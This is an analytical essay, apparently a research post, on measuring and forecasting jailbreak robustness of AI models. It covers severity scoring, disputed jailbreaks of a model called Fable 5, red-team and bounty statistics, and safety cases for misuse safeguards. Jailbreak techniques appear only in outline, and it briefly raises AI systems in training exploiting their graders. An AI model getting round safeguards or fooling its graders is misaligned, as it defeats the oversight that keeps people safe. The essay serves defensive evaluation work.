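
| Axis | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or other models already do the same | The output significantly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
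| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The total score determines which of five levels a jailbreak receives, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain is CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Assessors may raise the level if they think the formula understates the danger, but may not lower it.

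Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak would have scored at a serious level. A jailbreak that produced the same finding today would score CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw and the gain is zero.

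If Anthropic's account of what Amazon found is accurate, that jailbreak would also score CJS-0, even though newspapers had described it within a week. Anthropic helped write the scale after the dispute began, so this score is not independent. An assessor who believed the technique could reach harder vulnerabilities would score it higher.

Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is a sensible way to judge how much harm it adds. But if one company releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of every comparable model score lower, even though the world has become more dangerous. A falling average score could therefore mean either that defences have improved or that the least careful developer has released a model as capable as its competitors'.

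None of the axes measures how novel the mechanism is. A new kind of attack that unlocks only what a public scanner can do is rated CJS-0, while a combination of role-play and encoding that gives expert help with many attacks could be rated critical. The count of new families can therefore rise while severity scores fall, or the reverse.

Novelty can still affect the level indirectly. One listed reason for raising the level is that a jailbreak exploits a fundamental capability and has no near-term fix, which is more likely if existing repairs do not cover the mechanism. Moussouris's two judgements about Amazon's technique support different levels. If the technique gave attackers nothing new, it belongs at the bottom of the scale, but if nobody could fix it, that would be a reason to move it up.

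The fourth axis also makes the score depend on who knows about the technique. A universal jailbreak that a trusted researcher keeps secret scores lower than the same jailbreak made public, and its level could jump when it leaks. Criminals may also withhold techniques, for reasons discussed earlier, and assessors cannot score jailbreaks they don't know about.

### Old techniques and disputed claims

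More jailbreaks were reported the same week as Amazon's finding. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) describes a test by 0DIN, a company that pays researchers for jailbreaks and catalogues them. Eleven jailbreaks from the catalogue worked on Fable 5 on its first day. The same catalogue had yielded 91 working jailbreaks for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7.

The fall from 130 to 11 is encouraging, but it is hard to know how much of it is due to better safeguards. The suspension cut 0DIN's testing short, and Hall expected the number to rise. A catalogue of attacks that worked on earlier models will also tend to make those models look worse than a new one. Hall doesn't give the size of the catalogue or say how many of the 11 were universal. Because all 11 were already known, the test measures how well old techniques still work on a new release and can't measure how often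 people invent new ones.

Anthropic and Fortune's reporters trace the government's order to Amazon, but Hall attributes it to a different jailbreak, publicised by a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator. According to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, Pliny claimed that he used several AI agents together to get harmful cybersecurity and chemistry content from Fable 5. He later published what he said were the model's internal instructions.

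Anthropic replied that his examples did not prove a real jailbreak of its core safeguards, and it did not confirm that the instructions were genuine. It publishes such instructions itself and does not treat leaks of them as a security risk. Outsiders could settle the argument about the harmful content by repeating the attack and comparing the answers with those of weaker models. A claim made without a testable technique should raise the estimated chance of a serious jailbreak a little, depending on the claimant's record, but it should not be counted as a discovery.

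### Why both test results can be true

Finding no universal jailbreak is consistent with finding a narrow one within days, because a narrow jailbreak is much easier to find. Suppose Fable 5's safeguards cover 20 kinds of cyberattack task, and each technique an attacker tries has an independent 5% chance of working on each kind. Then 64% of techniques would work on at least one kind. Fewer than one in a thousand trillion would work on 15 or more, the share that FAR.AI's leaderboard requires for a universal jailbreak.

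In practice, a technique that works on one task often works on similar ones, so universal jailbreaks are far more common than this calculation implies. Even so, a defence can fail on some task almost every day and still never fail on most of the tasks it covers. As of 30 June, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and the leaderboard's tests in July did not find one.

Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, the UK AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks that were much more serious than anything Amazon reported. Penligent reports that they worked through long tasks such as developing exploits and appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* recounts that OpenAI first offered the model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The narrow jailbreak Amazon reported caused the bigger public crisis, partly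 because GPT-5.6 was not yet on sale. Headlines are therefore a poor way to rank models by robustness.

### How little one case says about rates

None of these accounts records how many hours Amazon's researchers spent, so we can't calculate the effort per jailbreak from this case. The calendar time is barely more informative. If finds like Amazon's arrive at random and the first took two days, the 95% confidence interval for the average wait runs from 13 hours to 11 weeks. Even that range is more precise than the evidence justifies, because this case became famous for how early the jailbreak came. A fair estimate would need the same measurement for every major release, including those that nobody broke in the first week.

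The case adds little to the claim about how often new jailbreak families arrive, because by most ways of counting, this jailbreak did not belong to a new one. Presenting a forbidden request as innocent work is one of the oldest kinds of jailbreak, and Anthropic stopped this example by retraining a classifier, without redesigning the system.

The case is also weak evidence of how quickly developers contain harm. Amazon's technique was usable for less than four days, but only because Anthropic switched off the whole product. Training the classifier and satisfying the government took until the end of the month. The people who found the jailbreak reported it promptly, which a criminal would not have done, so the case doesn't show how long Anthropic's own monitoring would have taken to detect it.

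## Past forecasts of robustness and how they turned out

People who predict that robustness will stay unsolved rarely attach a number or a date. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, set up a contest that required both. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. One benchmark was robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs described earlier. The other three measured capabilities in competition mathematics (MATH), exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) and video recognition (Something Something v2).

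| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Inside the forecasters' 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

Robustness was the only benchmark on which AI did worse than predicted. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying, because it suggested that capabilities were improving quickly and safety slowly. The CIFAR-10 record was 65.87% in October 2020 and rose by less than one point over the next 20 months.

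But the robustness result was only a mild surprise. It fell in the lower part of the forecasters' range, and they had given at least a 5% chance to a score that low or lower. They also had little reason to try hard, since the prizes averaged about $20 per person for each forecast. On some questions, Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty they could express.

The contrast with mathematics depends partly on luck. The 50.3% result on MATH came out on the day the forecasts closed. The previous record was about 7% (Steinhardt 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*). If the contest had closed a day earlier, the forecasters would have been too optimistic about mathematics as well.

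### What happened after 2022

The CIFAR-10 record passed 70.4% in 2023, six to eighteen months later than the forecasters expected. It reached 73.71% in 2024 and has not risen since. This is consistent with the slow growth that Bartoldson and colleagues predicted, but researchers may also have lost interest and stopped submitting models, since all 98 CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's comparison date from 2018 to 2024.

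Even the score for June 2025 depends on the contest's rules. The contest would resolve at 75.28%, the figure for MeanSparse, if it accepted scores under the standard attacks, and at 73.71% if it waited for adaptive attacks.

Steinhardt's review of the contest's second year scored only MATH and MMLU, so it offers no second test of whether forecasters overestimate robustness. The results for June 2023 were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Hypermind's forecasters again put MMLU far too low, although they had made new predictions only ten months before. Steinhardt and the forecasting site Metaculus did better, and both results fell well inside Steinhardt's range. In a separate tournament, AI experts looked more accurate than generalists with strong forecasting records. A year earlier, Steinhardt had thought experts were worse than the forecasters, based on hallway remarks. He now trusts experts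 more when they write down probabilities and have some incentive to be right.

A single benchmark is weak evidence. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench and reports that measuring the size of an attacker's changes in several ways reveals failures that the usual score misses. Comparing robustness with capability on the same images doesn't help much either. The best ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 was already 99.37% in 2019, by Bunzel's count, and is now 99.5%. Robustness has been catching up only because ordinary accuracy had almost no room left to rise.

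### FAR.AI's odds from 2023

FAR.AI, which later built the leaderboard of jailbreak prices, published a forecast in March 2023. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before "transformative AI", a 45% chance that they would solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never would.

The essay deliberately sets a low bar, counting robustness as solved if nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. Attackers could still trick an AI system into giving them 10% more in a trade, or even divert most of its resources for a while, as long as the damage was not permanent and they eventually ran out of tricks. So robustness could be "solved" while the existence claim remained true. The word "practically" makes the definition partly a cost claim, the limit on damage makes it partly a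 containment claim, and the requirement that attackers run out of tricks is a claim about arrival.

One objection is that the definition leaves unclear whether a robust model is one that cannot be exploited or one that will not be. A developer might deter every attacker while its model stayed easy to break. In the extreme case, an AI system that had taken over the world would count as robust, because nobody could exploit it any longer. Timed attacks by experts are evidence about whether a model can be exploited, while the lack of catastrophes so far is evidence about whether it will be, and could reflect too few motivated attackers or models that were not yet dangerous enough. The distinction also affects priorities, since someone who expects deterrence and access controls to work will see less need for robustness research.

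The essay gives three reasons why a solution might follow transformative AI. Far more money would go into robustness once much of the economy depended on vulnerable systems, AI would make the research cheaper, and the balance might shift towards defenders, as it did in cryptography. Codebreakers kept defeating new ciphers for decades. The DES standard, introduced in 1975, was broken in 1999, but its successor, AES, had withstood more than twenty years of scrutiny when the essay appeared. The argument that robustness will never be solved is that progress in machine learning helps attackers as well as defenders, so the balance may not change. The comparison with cryptography seems weaker for chatbots than for image classifiers with robustness proofs, because a cipher is a fixed procedure and cryptographers can define exactly what counts as breaking it, but nobody has an exact definition of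 a harmful answer.

FAR.AI's own experiments with Go gave it another reason for pessimism. Its researchers trained a program to exploit KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. The training used less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and the attacking program won 97% of its games. Letting KataGo look further ahead helped, but a later version of the attack still won 76% of the time when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. These results are a reason not to rely on the forecast that attackers will fail once their targets become much more capable.

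### How the essay's predictions have held up

The three probabilities can't yet be scored because the essay gives no dates and no test for transformative AI. If such AI arrives before anyone solves robustness, the first possibility is ruled out, and the probabilities of the other two rise to 56% and 44%.

The essay's best guess, which is easier to check, was that a moderately resourced attacker could exploit every machine-learning system that does a non-trivial task. For language models, this has held up well as a claim that exploits exist, given the UK AI Security Institute's results. Howe and colleagues likewise wrote in 2025 that even leading models remained vulnerable to jailbreaks and prompt injections, despite concerted efforts to protect them.

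The essay's claim about how hard attacks are has held up less well. It said most attackers can't break into operating systems remotely, while AI systems were often "alarmingly easy" to exploit. Some models, such as Grok 4.5, are still easy to exploit, but experts now need hours to break the best-defended ones. AI security has become more like software security, at least for a few companies and subjects.

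The essay was also right that greater capability would not be enough to make models robust. OpenAI's 700,000 GPU hours of automated jailbreak searches suggest that heavy spending on robustness can begin before transformative AI arrives. The essay said that detecting attacks and learning from them during use was under-explored and might be sufficient. Anthropic's current strategy for Fable 5 relies heavily on the detection part of this approach.

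None of this tests the essay's main concern, that AI systems in training will exploit the "helper" systems that grade or inspect them, such as a model that scores answers in place of a human judge. Outside attackers' failure to jailbreak a chatbot provides little evidence about whether a system in training can fool its grader.

There is also little evidence of how close the world has come to the catastrophe in the definition. Gleave (2025), in *AI in 2025*, counted AI-assisted crime among the harms that became more visible that year. Such crime is serious, but it doesn't show whether attackers could cause a catastrophe.

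### What laboratories and public agencies predict

Public statements about whether jailbreaks are solvable sound more contradictory than they are, because they concern different claims.

| Date | Source | Position | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | It has found universal jailbreaks in every system tested | Existence |
| 2026 | Researchers at Anthropic | No defence is perfectly robust, and adversaries typically develop new attacks | Existence and arrival |
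| June 2026 | Anthropic, at the launch of Fable 5 | Universal jailbreaks should be slow and costly enough for the company to stop them before large-scale use | Cost and containment |
| 2026 | Anthropic | Full robustness is probably impossible for any model | Existence |
| 2026 | UK AI Security Institute, on GPT-5.6 | More testing would probably turn up jailbreaks like those already fixed | Arrival, but of variants |

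None of these statements predicts a model without jailbreaks. A headline that a laboratory "admits" it can't prevent every attack therefore adds almost nothing to an estimate of robustness. A developer loses little by conceding this, and the concession prepares customers for the next failure.

The statements about cost and containment matter more, but they contain no figures. Anthropic doesn't specify how many hours are "slow", how many dollars are "costly" or how much misuse is "large-scale", so almost any outcome could be consistent with its goal. Davies expects attacks to keep growing more complex but doesn't say by how much. These statements are closer to Steinhardt's hallway remarks than to his forecasters' probabilities, so they deserve little weight.

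### How the wording decides the answer

Forecasting platforms have more practice at writing precise questions, but their questions can still be ambiguous. Soon after the June 2023 deadline, a version of GPT-4 that could run code scored 84.3% on MATH, almost 15 points above the June record. One reader thought this should count towards a Metaculus question because the question's text didn't rule it out. Someone replied that a comment from early 2022 had banned such tools. A question about jailbreaks likewise needs rules on whether to count attackers who use AI agents, inside information or a copy of the model's weights.

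Shorter predictions require even more judgment from the grader. The State of AI Report, an annual review, graded ten of its 2025 predictions in 2026 and found two hits, three misses and five that were partly right. One of its predictions for the following year is, in full, "AGI 2027." Another is that an "AI-led" cyberattack will steal a leading laboratory's model, without specifying how much of the attack people may direct. By contrast, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that 69 of 111 questions had resolved unambiguously by June 2023, and some of the other 42 had deadlines still to come.

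The probability that a jailbreak forecast resolves yes can depend heavily on the attacker's budget. "Will anyone find a jailbreak?" is nearly certain to resolve yes for any popular model. If the question is instead whether attackers will find a universal jailbreak within T hours of work, and such discoveries occur at random, once every H hours of work on average, the probability of yes is 1 − e<sup>−T/H</sup>.

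| Average hours per universal jailbreak | Chance within 100 hours | Chance within 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 10% | Over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 63% |

The 10,000 hours are plausible, because at the pace of Anthropic's week-long public demonstration, participants would reach that total in under three weeks. A forecasting question that sets no limit on attack hours would therefore resolve much the same way for a model that takes ten hours to break as for one that takes a thousand.

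Who the attacker is matters just as much. Bounty hunters spent over 1,000 hours on Fable 5 before its launch without finding a universal jailbreak. If a new team were no more productive per hour, its chance of finding one in 100 hours would be at most about 26%, with 95% confidence. The UK AI Security Institute broke GPT-5.5 in six hours. Based on that single search, a similar team's chance of doing so in 100 hours would be between 34% and almost 100%, with 95% confidence. The two estimates are for different models as well as different attackers, so a forecaster can't simply average them.

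### Three questions for the end of 2027

The questions below concern the most capable model that Anthropic sells to the general public on 1 July 2027, and they close on 31 December. They would work equally well for another developer's model. None of them is about whether the model can be jailbroken at all, because it almost certainly can.

| | Cost | Arrival | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Will the team find one technique that gets accurate, detailed answers to at least 75% of the requests? | Will any successful attack use a mechanism outside the MLCommons list of 17, as it stood at the end of 2026? | In at least four of five drills, will the company block the technique within 72 hours of its first success? |
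| Domain | Biological weapons, with 72 requests that the company has not seen | Writing working exploits for software flaws | Cyberattacks on test systems |
| Attacker | Three experienced testers from the UK AI Security Institute, using ordinary accounts | Anyone who joins an open bounty programme | A hired team with a different working universal jailbreak for each drill, unknown to the company's monitoring staff |
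| Budget | 100 hours between them and $20,000 in fees | The programme's first 2,000 logged hours | 20 accounts and 30 days per drill |
| Judge | Two biologists who compare the answers with those of an unprotected model | Three outside researchers, by majority vote | An outside auditor with access to the company's logs |

Each question is void if nobody runs the test, or if the attackers give up without a success before using their full budget. Without this rule, a "no" could simply mean that nobody tried. Biologists judge the results of the first test because the automated grader on FAR.AI's leaderboard missed a third of the real jailbreaks in that domain.

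The arrival question uses a fixed list so that reclassifying old attacks can't produce a "yes". But the list's 17 mechanisms are so broad that almost any new attack might fit one of them. The judges should therefore also record whether the developer's existing repairs would have stopped each attack. Bounty hunters may also exaggerate their hours, which would make new mechanisms look rarer than they are.

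Containment has to be tested with a drill because real criminals don't announce when they first used a jailbreak. The 72 hours start at the first harmful answer, not when someone reports it to the company. Switching off the whole model doesn't count as blocking the technique, because otherwise Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 would have looked like a fast repair.

Based on the record so far, the probability of "yes" on the cost question is perhaps 75%. The Institute has broken every system it reports testing, and the longest time it reports for biology is a little over seven hours, but a 2027 model should have better safeguards, which lowers the estimate. For the arrival question, about 20% seems reasonable, given how often attackers recombine known techniques and how many of the new mechanisms came with new kinds of product. The containment question has no comparable public record, so a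 forecast far from 50% would need inside knowledge of the company's monitoring.

*Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) argues that AI forecasts rarely inform a specific decision. Its example is a tournament question about how many papers on language processing would appear online by 2030. The cost question could avoid this problem if the developer committed in advance to act on the result, for example by limiting detailed biology answers to vetted customers should the testers succeed within their 100 hours.

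## What a safety case can claim about unknown attacks

A developer that promises to act on a red-team result has to decide beforehand which result would justify releasing the model. Safety engineers make such decisions with a safety case. Shah and colleagues define a safety case using a UK Ministry of Defence standard, under which a case covers "a given application in a given environment". A case for a chatbot therefore applies to one model with particular safeguards and users, and the developer has to revise it when any of those change.

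### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

Suppose a publisher of detective novels wants to show that its chatbot won't spoil the books. It claims that at most one reader in a thousand will learn a murderer's name. Its evidence is that 50 hired testers tried for a week and failed. Its argument is that the testers were at least as cunning as real readers and used the same chatbot. A defeater is a fact that stops the evidence from supporting the claim, even though the evidence is still true. For example, all 50 testers might have written in English, while a third of readers write in Spanish.

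*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case for a hypothetical AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The top claim, that the assistant does not raise the risk above a stated threshold, rests on three others: the assistant can add that much risk only by helping novices along one known route, the risk along that route stays below the threshold with the safeguards and procedures in place, and the developer will keep the safeguards in place.

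The evidence for the last of these is thin. It consists of the developer's own commitments and a judgement that no outsider is likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove the safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a real counterexample. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on its human-feedback platforms, where about 50,000 people had around 133 million exchanges with its models. Nobody had to remove the classifiers, because they had never covered that traffic. No amount of red-teaming the public product could have revealed the gap.

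The UK AI Security Institute's guidance, *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, sets out five steps for building a case. The developer states what the safeguards must prevent and who might attack them, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are enough. The list should include "maintenance safeguards", which keep the other safeguards effective over time. The Institute also wants third parties to gather or check some of the evidence.

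### From red-team hours to estimated risk

Clymer and colleagues relate risk to how long red-teamers take to get harmful requests answered. Experts first write a set of requests that represents the steps to causing harm. Red-teamers try to get as many answered as they can, in any order, and the developer plots requests answered against hours spent. Account bans would interrupt this work, so the system lets the red-teamers continue and adds a time penalty for each ban. A second team sets the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account.

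An "uplift model" turns these hours into risk. In its simplest form,

annual risk = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

The average depends on how long people persist. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and count a project as an attempt once it has lasted two weeks. If r requests take r/Q days with an unprotected assistant, and evading the safeguards for those requests takes a further E(r) days, then

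chance of success after r/Q + E(r) days with safeguards = chance after r/Q days without them

So the safeguards delay the attacker, and the risk falls because some people give up. (The printed equation for the risk with no assistant at all uses the unprotected assistant's success curve, apparently a misprint.)

Suppose 20 people a year make an attempt, and anyone who finishes has a 10% chance of success. The other figures in the table are also invented.

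| Situation | Days needed to finish | Share who persist that long | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 180 | 2% | 0.04 |
| Unprotected assistant | 30 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 90 | 10% | 0.20 |

The unprotected assistant adds 0.96 successes a year and the protected one adds 0.16, so the safeguards remove five-sixths of the added risk. But if 30% of people would persist for 90 days, the protected assistant adds 0.56, 3.5 times as much, even though the red-team result is the same. The persistence estimate comes from a survey of experts, who have very few cases to go on, and more red-teaming would not improve it.

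The model also assumes that each attacker has to find their own jailbreak. If somebody posts a universal jailbreak online, the 60 extra days shrink to almost nothing and the risk returns to about one success a year. Clymer and colleagues therefore keep the red team working after release and allow it to look for jailbreaks on social media and black markets. Their hypothetical developer also buys jailbreaks when the price falls to what a novice might pay.

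### Claiming that no attack exists

No commercial chatbot has the proof that this claim would need, and one successful jailbreak defeats it.

A related claim, which is easier to defend, is that the model can't give dangerous help even if it complies with a request. Shah and colleagues call this an inability safety case. If the claim is true, jailbreaks don't matter. The evidence comes from testing the model without safeguards, and the claim fails if someone draws out a capability that the testers missed. The evidence also stops supporting the claim once the developer trains the model further or gives it new tools. Developers can try to preserve inability by filtering dangerous material out of the training data or making the model "unlearn" it, but Clymer and colleagues note that researchers have got around current unlearning methods. Developers can no longer plausibly claim inability in cybersecurity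 for the strongest models.

### Claiming that an attack costs too much

A claim about how much effort an attack takes has to specify the attacker, the resources available and the target. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that the four people who got through all eight questions in the company's week-long public demonstration each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. That supports a claim that someone with two or three working days would probably have failed. Anthropic warns against applying the result directly to its products, which use smaller classifiers and aim to block fewer harmless requests.

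The quality of the red team matters as much as the hours it spends. Clymer and colleagues want red-teamers who have a record of evading safeguards, earn large sums when they succeed and own no shares in the developer. The developer should not train the model on their attacks, except through the ordinary patching it will also use after release. Otherwise the safeguards may be tailored to one team's methods.

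Two kinds of defeater are especially likely. First, the real attacker may be better than the testers. Anthropic concedes that it may one day need to stop actors more sophisticated than its bounties and red-teaming can simulate, and its goal for January 2027 is a largely automated red team that outperforms the hundreds of people in its bounty programme. Second, the attacker may not need to search for a jailbreak, because someone else has published or sold one. In 2025 Anthropic paid up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, or $520 an hour for 50 hours of work. If a black market pays more, the people best able to find jailbreaks have a reason not to report them.

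A cost claim can therefore expire overnight. It also wears out more slowly as attack tools improve, even if nobody touches the model.

### How much a clean test adds

SC Media reports that bounty hunters made about 100,000 attempts to jailbreak Claude Fable 5 over an estimated 1,000 hours before its release. They found two narrow jailbreaks but no universal one. The rule of three gives an upper limit on the rate at which they found universal jailbreaks, but a safety case instead needs the chance that the next attackers will also fail.

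Engineers who certify software for reactors and aircraft have the same problem, because they hope never to see a failure. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) traces their approach to Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, who pointed out in 1993 that confirming a very low failure rate by testing would take infeasibly long. Laplace's method still gives an answer, but when no failures have been observed, that answer depends largely on the prior distribution. Peter Bishop, Strigini and others later developed conservative Bayesian inference, in which assessors state only the beliefs they can defend and calculate the worst result that any prior distribution consistent with those beliefs could give.

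For example, suppose a reviewer is willing to say only this: before any testing, there is a probability p that attackers like these have practically no chance of finding a universal jailbreak. In the worst case, all the remaining belief sits on a single discovery rate λ. After n clean hours, the chance that the next m hours are also clean is

[p + (1 − p)e<sup>−λ(n + m)</sup>] ÷ [p + (1 − p)e<sup>−λn</sup>]

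The reviewer chooses the λ that minimizes the chance of m further clean hours after n clean hours of testing. If m equals n, the minimum is 2√p/(1 + √p). With p at 10% and 1,000 clean hours, the worst λ is about one jailbreak per 700 hours. At that rate, a clean test could still happen by chance, but a jailbreak is likely in the next 1,000 hours. The table shows the minimum chance of further clean hours after a clean test of 1,000 hours.

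| Confidence before testing | Next 100 hours | Next 1,000 hours | Next 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78% | 18% | 2% |
| 10% | 90% | 48% | 16% |
| 50% | 97% | 83% | 60% |
| 90% | Over 99% | 97% | 93% |

Even a sceptic can learn a lot from a clean test about the next 100 hours. Over longer periods, the minimum confidence it supports falls towards the reviewer's original confidence, so for an unlimited future the test adds nothing. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, work out worst cases of this kind for collections of possible starting beliefs.

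Even these figures overstate the evidence from a red-team exercise, because the formula treats red-team hours like hours of normal operation. A reactor's shutdown system will face much the same demands next year as this year, but attackers read about earlier attempts and choose something else. Red-team hours also provide overlapping evidence, because attempts based on the same idea tend to fail together. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the conservative method to tests that may be related in this way.

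An hour of skilled attack reveals far more weaknesses than an hour of ordinary use. Its only disadvantage as evidence is that it is harder to project forward. Hours of real attacks on the released product would be easier to project, but only if the company notices every success. Unlike a plane crash, a jailbreak can easily go undetected, and the company would then count that hour as clean operation.

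### Claiming that repair will come in time

A containment claim is that attackers will find jailbreaks and that each will work only for a limited time. The discovery rate is directly relevant to this claim, but it must include every jailbreak that gets past the current defence, even those from known families.

Suppose effective jailbreaks arrive at random at rate r, and each stays open for time T. A jailbreak is open now if it arrived within the last T days. The expected number of such arrivals is rT, and the chance that there were none is e<sup>−rT</sup>, so

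share of time with at least one jailbreak open = 1 − e<sup>−rT</sup>

| Jailbreaks a year | Days each stays open | Share of time with at least one open |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1 | 6% |
| 4 | 10 | 10% |
| 4 | 60 | 48% |
| 1 | 240 | 48% |

Even when new jailbreaks are rare, detecting them late can leave a developer exposed. A developer that faces one jailbreak a year and takes eight months to notice it is far more exposed than one that faces two a month and fixes each within a day.

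When the times vary, T is their mean, and one long exposure can dominate it. If three jailbreaks last three days each and a fourth goes unnoticed for 231 days, the mean is 60 days and the developer is exposed 48% of the time, though it could truthfully report a median of three days.

Anthropic has made a numerical containment claim. In its 2025 report, Anthropic expects highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available "1 day out of 5–10, or less". If each stayed open for 10 days, that would allow roughly four to eight a year. The figure leaves out jailbreaks that attackers keep to themselves. Anthropic considers these unlikely to matter because, to stay secret and useful, such a jailbreak would have to go undiscovered for a long time by bounty hunters and everyone who posts jailbreaks publicly. This argument is reasonable for a lone novice but weaker for a well-funded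 group.

The protection a short window gives depends on how long the attacker needs. If some jailbreak is open 10% of the time, someone who needs 30 days of help would take about 300 days to get it. Someone who needs one afternoon only has to wait for the next jailbreak, and at four a year there is a 98% chance that at least one arrives within a year. Anthropic assumes in its safety case that would-be weapon makers need dozens of answers over weeks or months. The company acknowledges that a novice might instead get a good plan quickly and carry it out without further help, which would defeat much of the argument.

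Clymer and colleagues test their one-month deadline for correction with a simulation in which novices start projects at random times and a universal jailbreak then suddenly makes the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to pass the threshold because projects take time, so they judge the deadline short enough. They word the claim so that the month starts when the developer identifies the problem, which leaves two months for detection. If a jailbreak goes unnoticed for longer, the case fails even if the repair is prompt.

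### How fast developers can repair

Repair can be quick. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested a defence that saw one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies. A language model wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each example, and the team trained an input classifier on them. This cut the success rate of the same strategies by a factor of more than 240, and that of variants the classifier had not seen by a factor of more than 15. One such variant used Morse code, where the training attacks had used a Caesar cipher. Without the imitations, attacks of both kinds succeeded about 12% of the time on average, compared with 1.3% with them.

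The researchers had prepared the variants beforehand, so no attacker studied the repaired classifier to find a way around it. The experiment also assumed that a later review would identify successful jailbreaks, so it did not test detection.

Anthropic ran a similar test on about 16,000 prompts from its own red-teaming, split by date. Training on imitations of the earlier prompts reduced the success rate of the later ones from 11% to 0.53%, but the later attackers were again trying to beat the old defence, not the new one. The training also raised the share of questions wrongly blocked in one advanced biology set from 17.9% to 21.5%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and checking it took one to two hours, though deploying it could take days. Anthropic's plan allowed 1 to 10 days for adjustments like this, and weeks to months for an attack that requires a new kind of defence.

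Companies now use versions of this approach in their products. After the suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic announced a team to monitor the main jailbreak reporting channels around the clock, and promised to start deploying preliminary fixes for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. OpenAI retests GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks it found earlier. It also monitors high-risk users across conversations, which could catch an attacker who spreads a request over several conversations. OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute have also tested prototype biology safeguards in repeated rounds, with repairs after each.

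These measures mostly shorten the time between a report and a fix. A watched reporting channel doesn't help with a jailbreak that nobody reports, so the claim still depends on monitoring that can detect an unfamiliar attack in ordinary traffic. Drills like those in the containment question for 2027 would test that monitoring. Clymer and colleagues also suggest a way to test repair when jailbreaks are rare. Whenever a red-teamer finds one, the developer makes several variations, gives each to a different red-teamer, and records how far each variation gets before patching stops it.

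A containment claim stops being valid when attackers become faster, because they can then do more harm in the same ten days. It also stops being valid if the developer can no longer monitor or update the model. If the weights are public, no patch can reach the copies, so T has no upper limit. At four jailbreaks a year, the chance that at least one jailbreak is permanently open then reaches 63% after three months and 98% after a year. Clymer and colleagues leave such models out of their safety case. A developer that releases weights has to argue that the model lacks the dangerous ability, or that society can withstand its misuse, for example because AI has helped defenders secure critical infrastructure. Theft has the same effect as release, so a containment claim for a private model also depends on how well the developer guards the weights.

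### Claiming that the remaining harm is tolerable

The final claim combines the others with an estimate of what an attacker could do. Clymer and colleagues propose that a developer convert its qualitative risk levels into a number and compare the uplift model's output with that number. In its 2025 report, Anthropic instead considers whether the safeguards put "significant obstacles" in the most likely paths to a weapon.

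Evidence that jailbroken answers are worse than unrestricted ones supports the claim. On seven of the eight questions in Anthropic's public demonstration, the successful answers contained less of the relevant detail than an unprotected model's. But participants moved on as soon as an answer passed, so they had no reason to match the unprotected model. The UK AI Security Institute's jailbreaks reduced accuracy very little, so a cautious safety case should not rely on jailbroken answers being much worse.

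One defeater is a route to harm that needs only a few answers, which Clymer and colleagues admit their method handles badly. Another is that a widely shared jailbreak could lead people to make attempts they would never have made otherwise, while the uplift model holds the number of attempts fixed. The claim no longer applies once the model becomes more capable, or once a step that doesn't involve AI, such as buying equipment, becomes easier.

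The total risk from all models can be too high even when the risk from one is tolerable. Timm and colleagues point out that people can try other models when one refuses their request. A developer can show that its own model adds little risk even if an attacker gets everything he needs from a competitor's.

### Can anyone put numbers on attacks nobody has seen?

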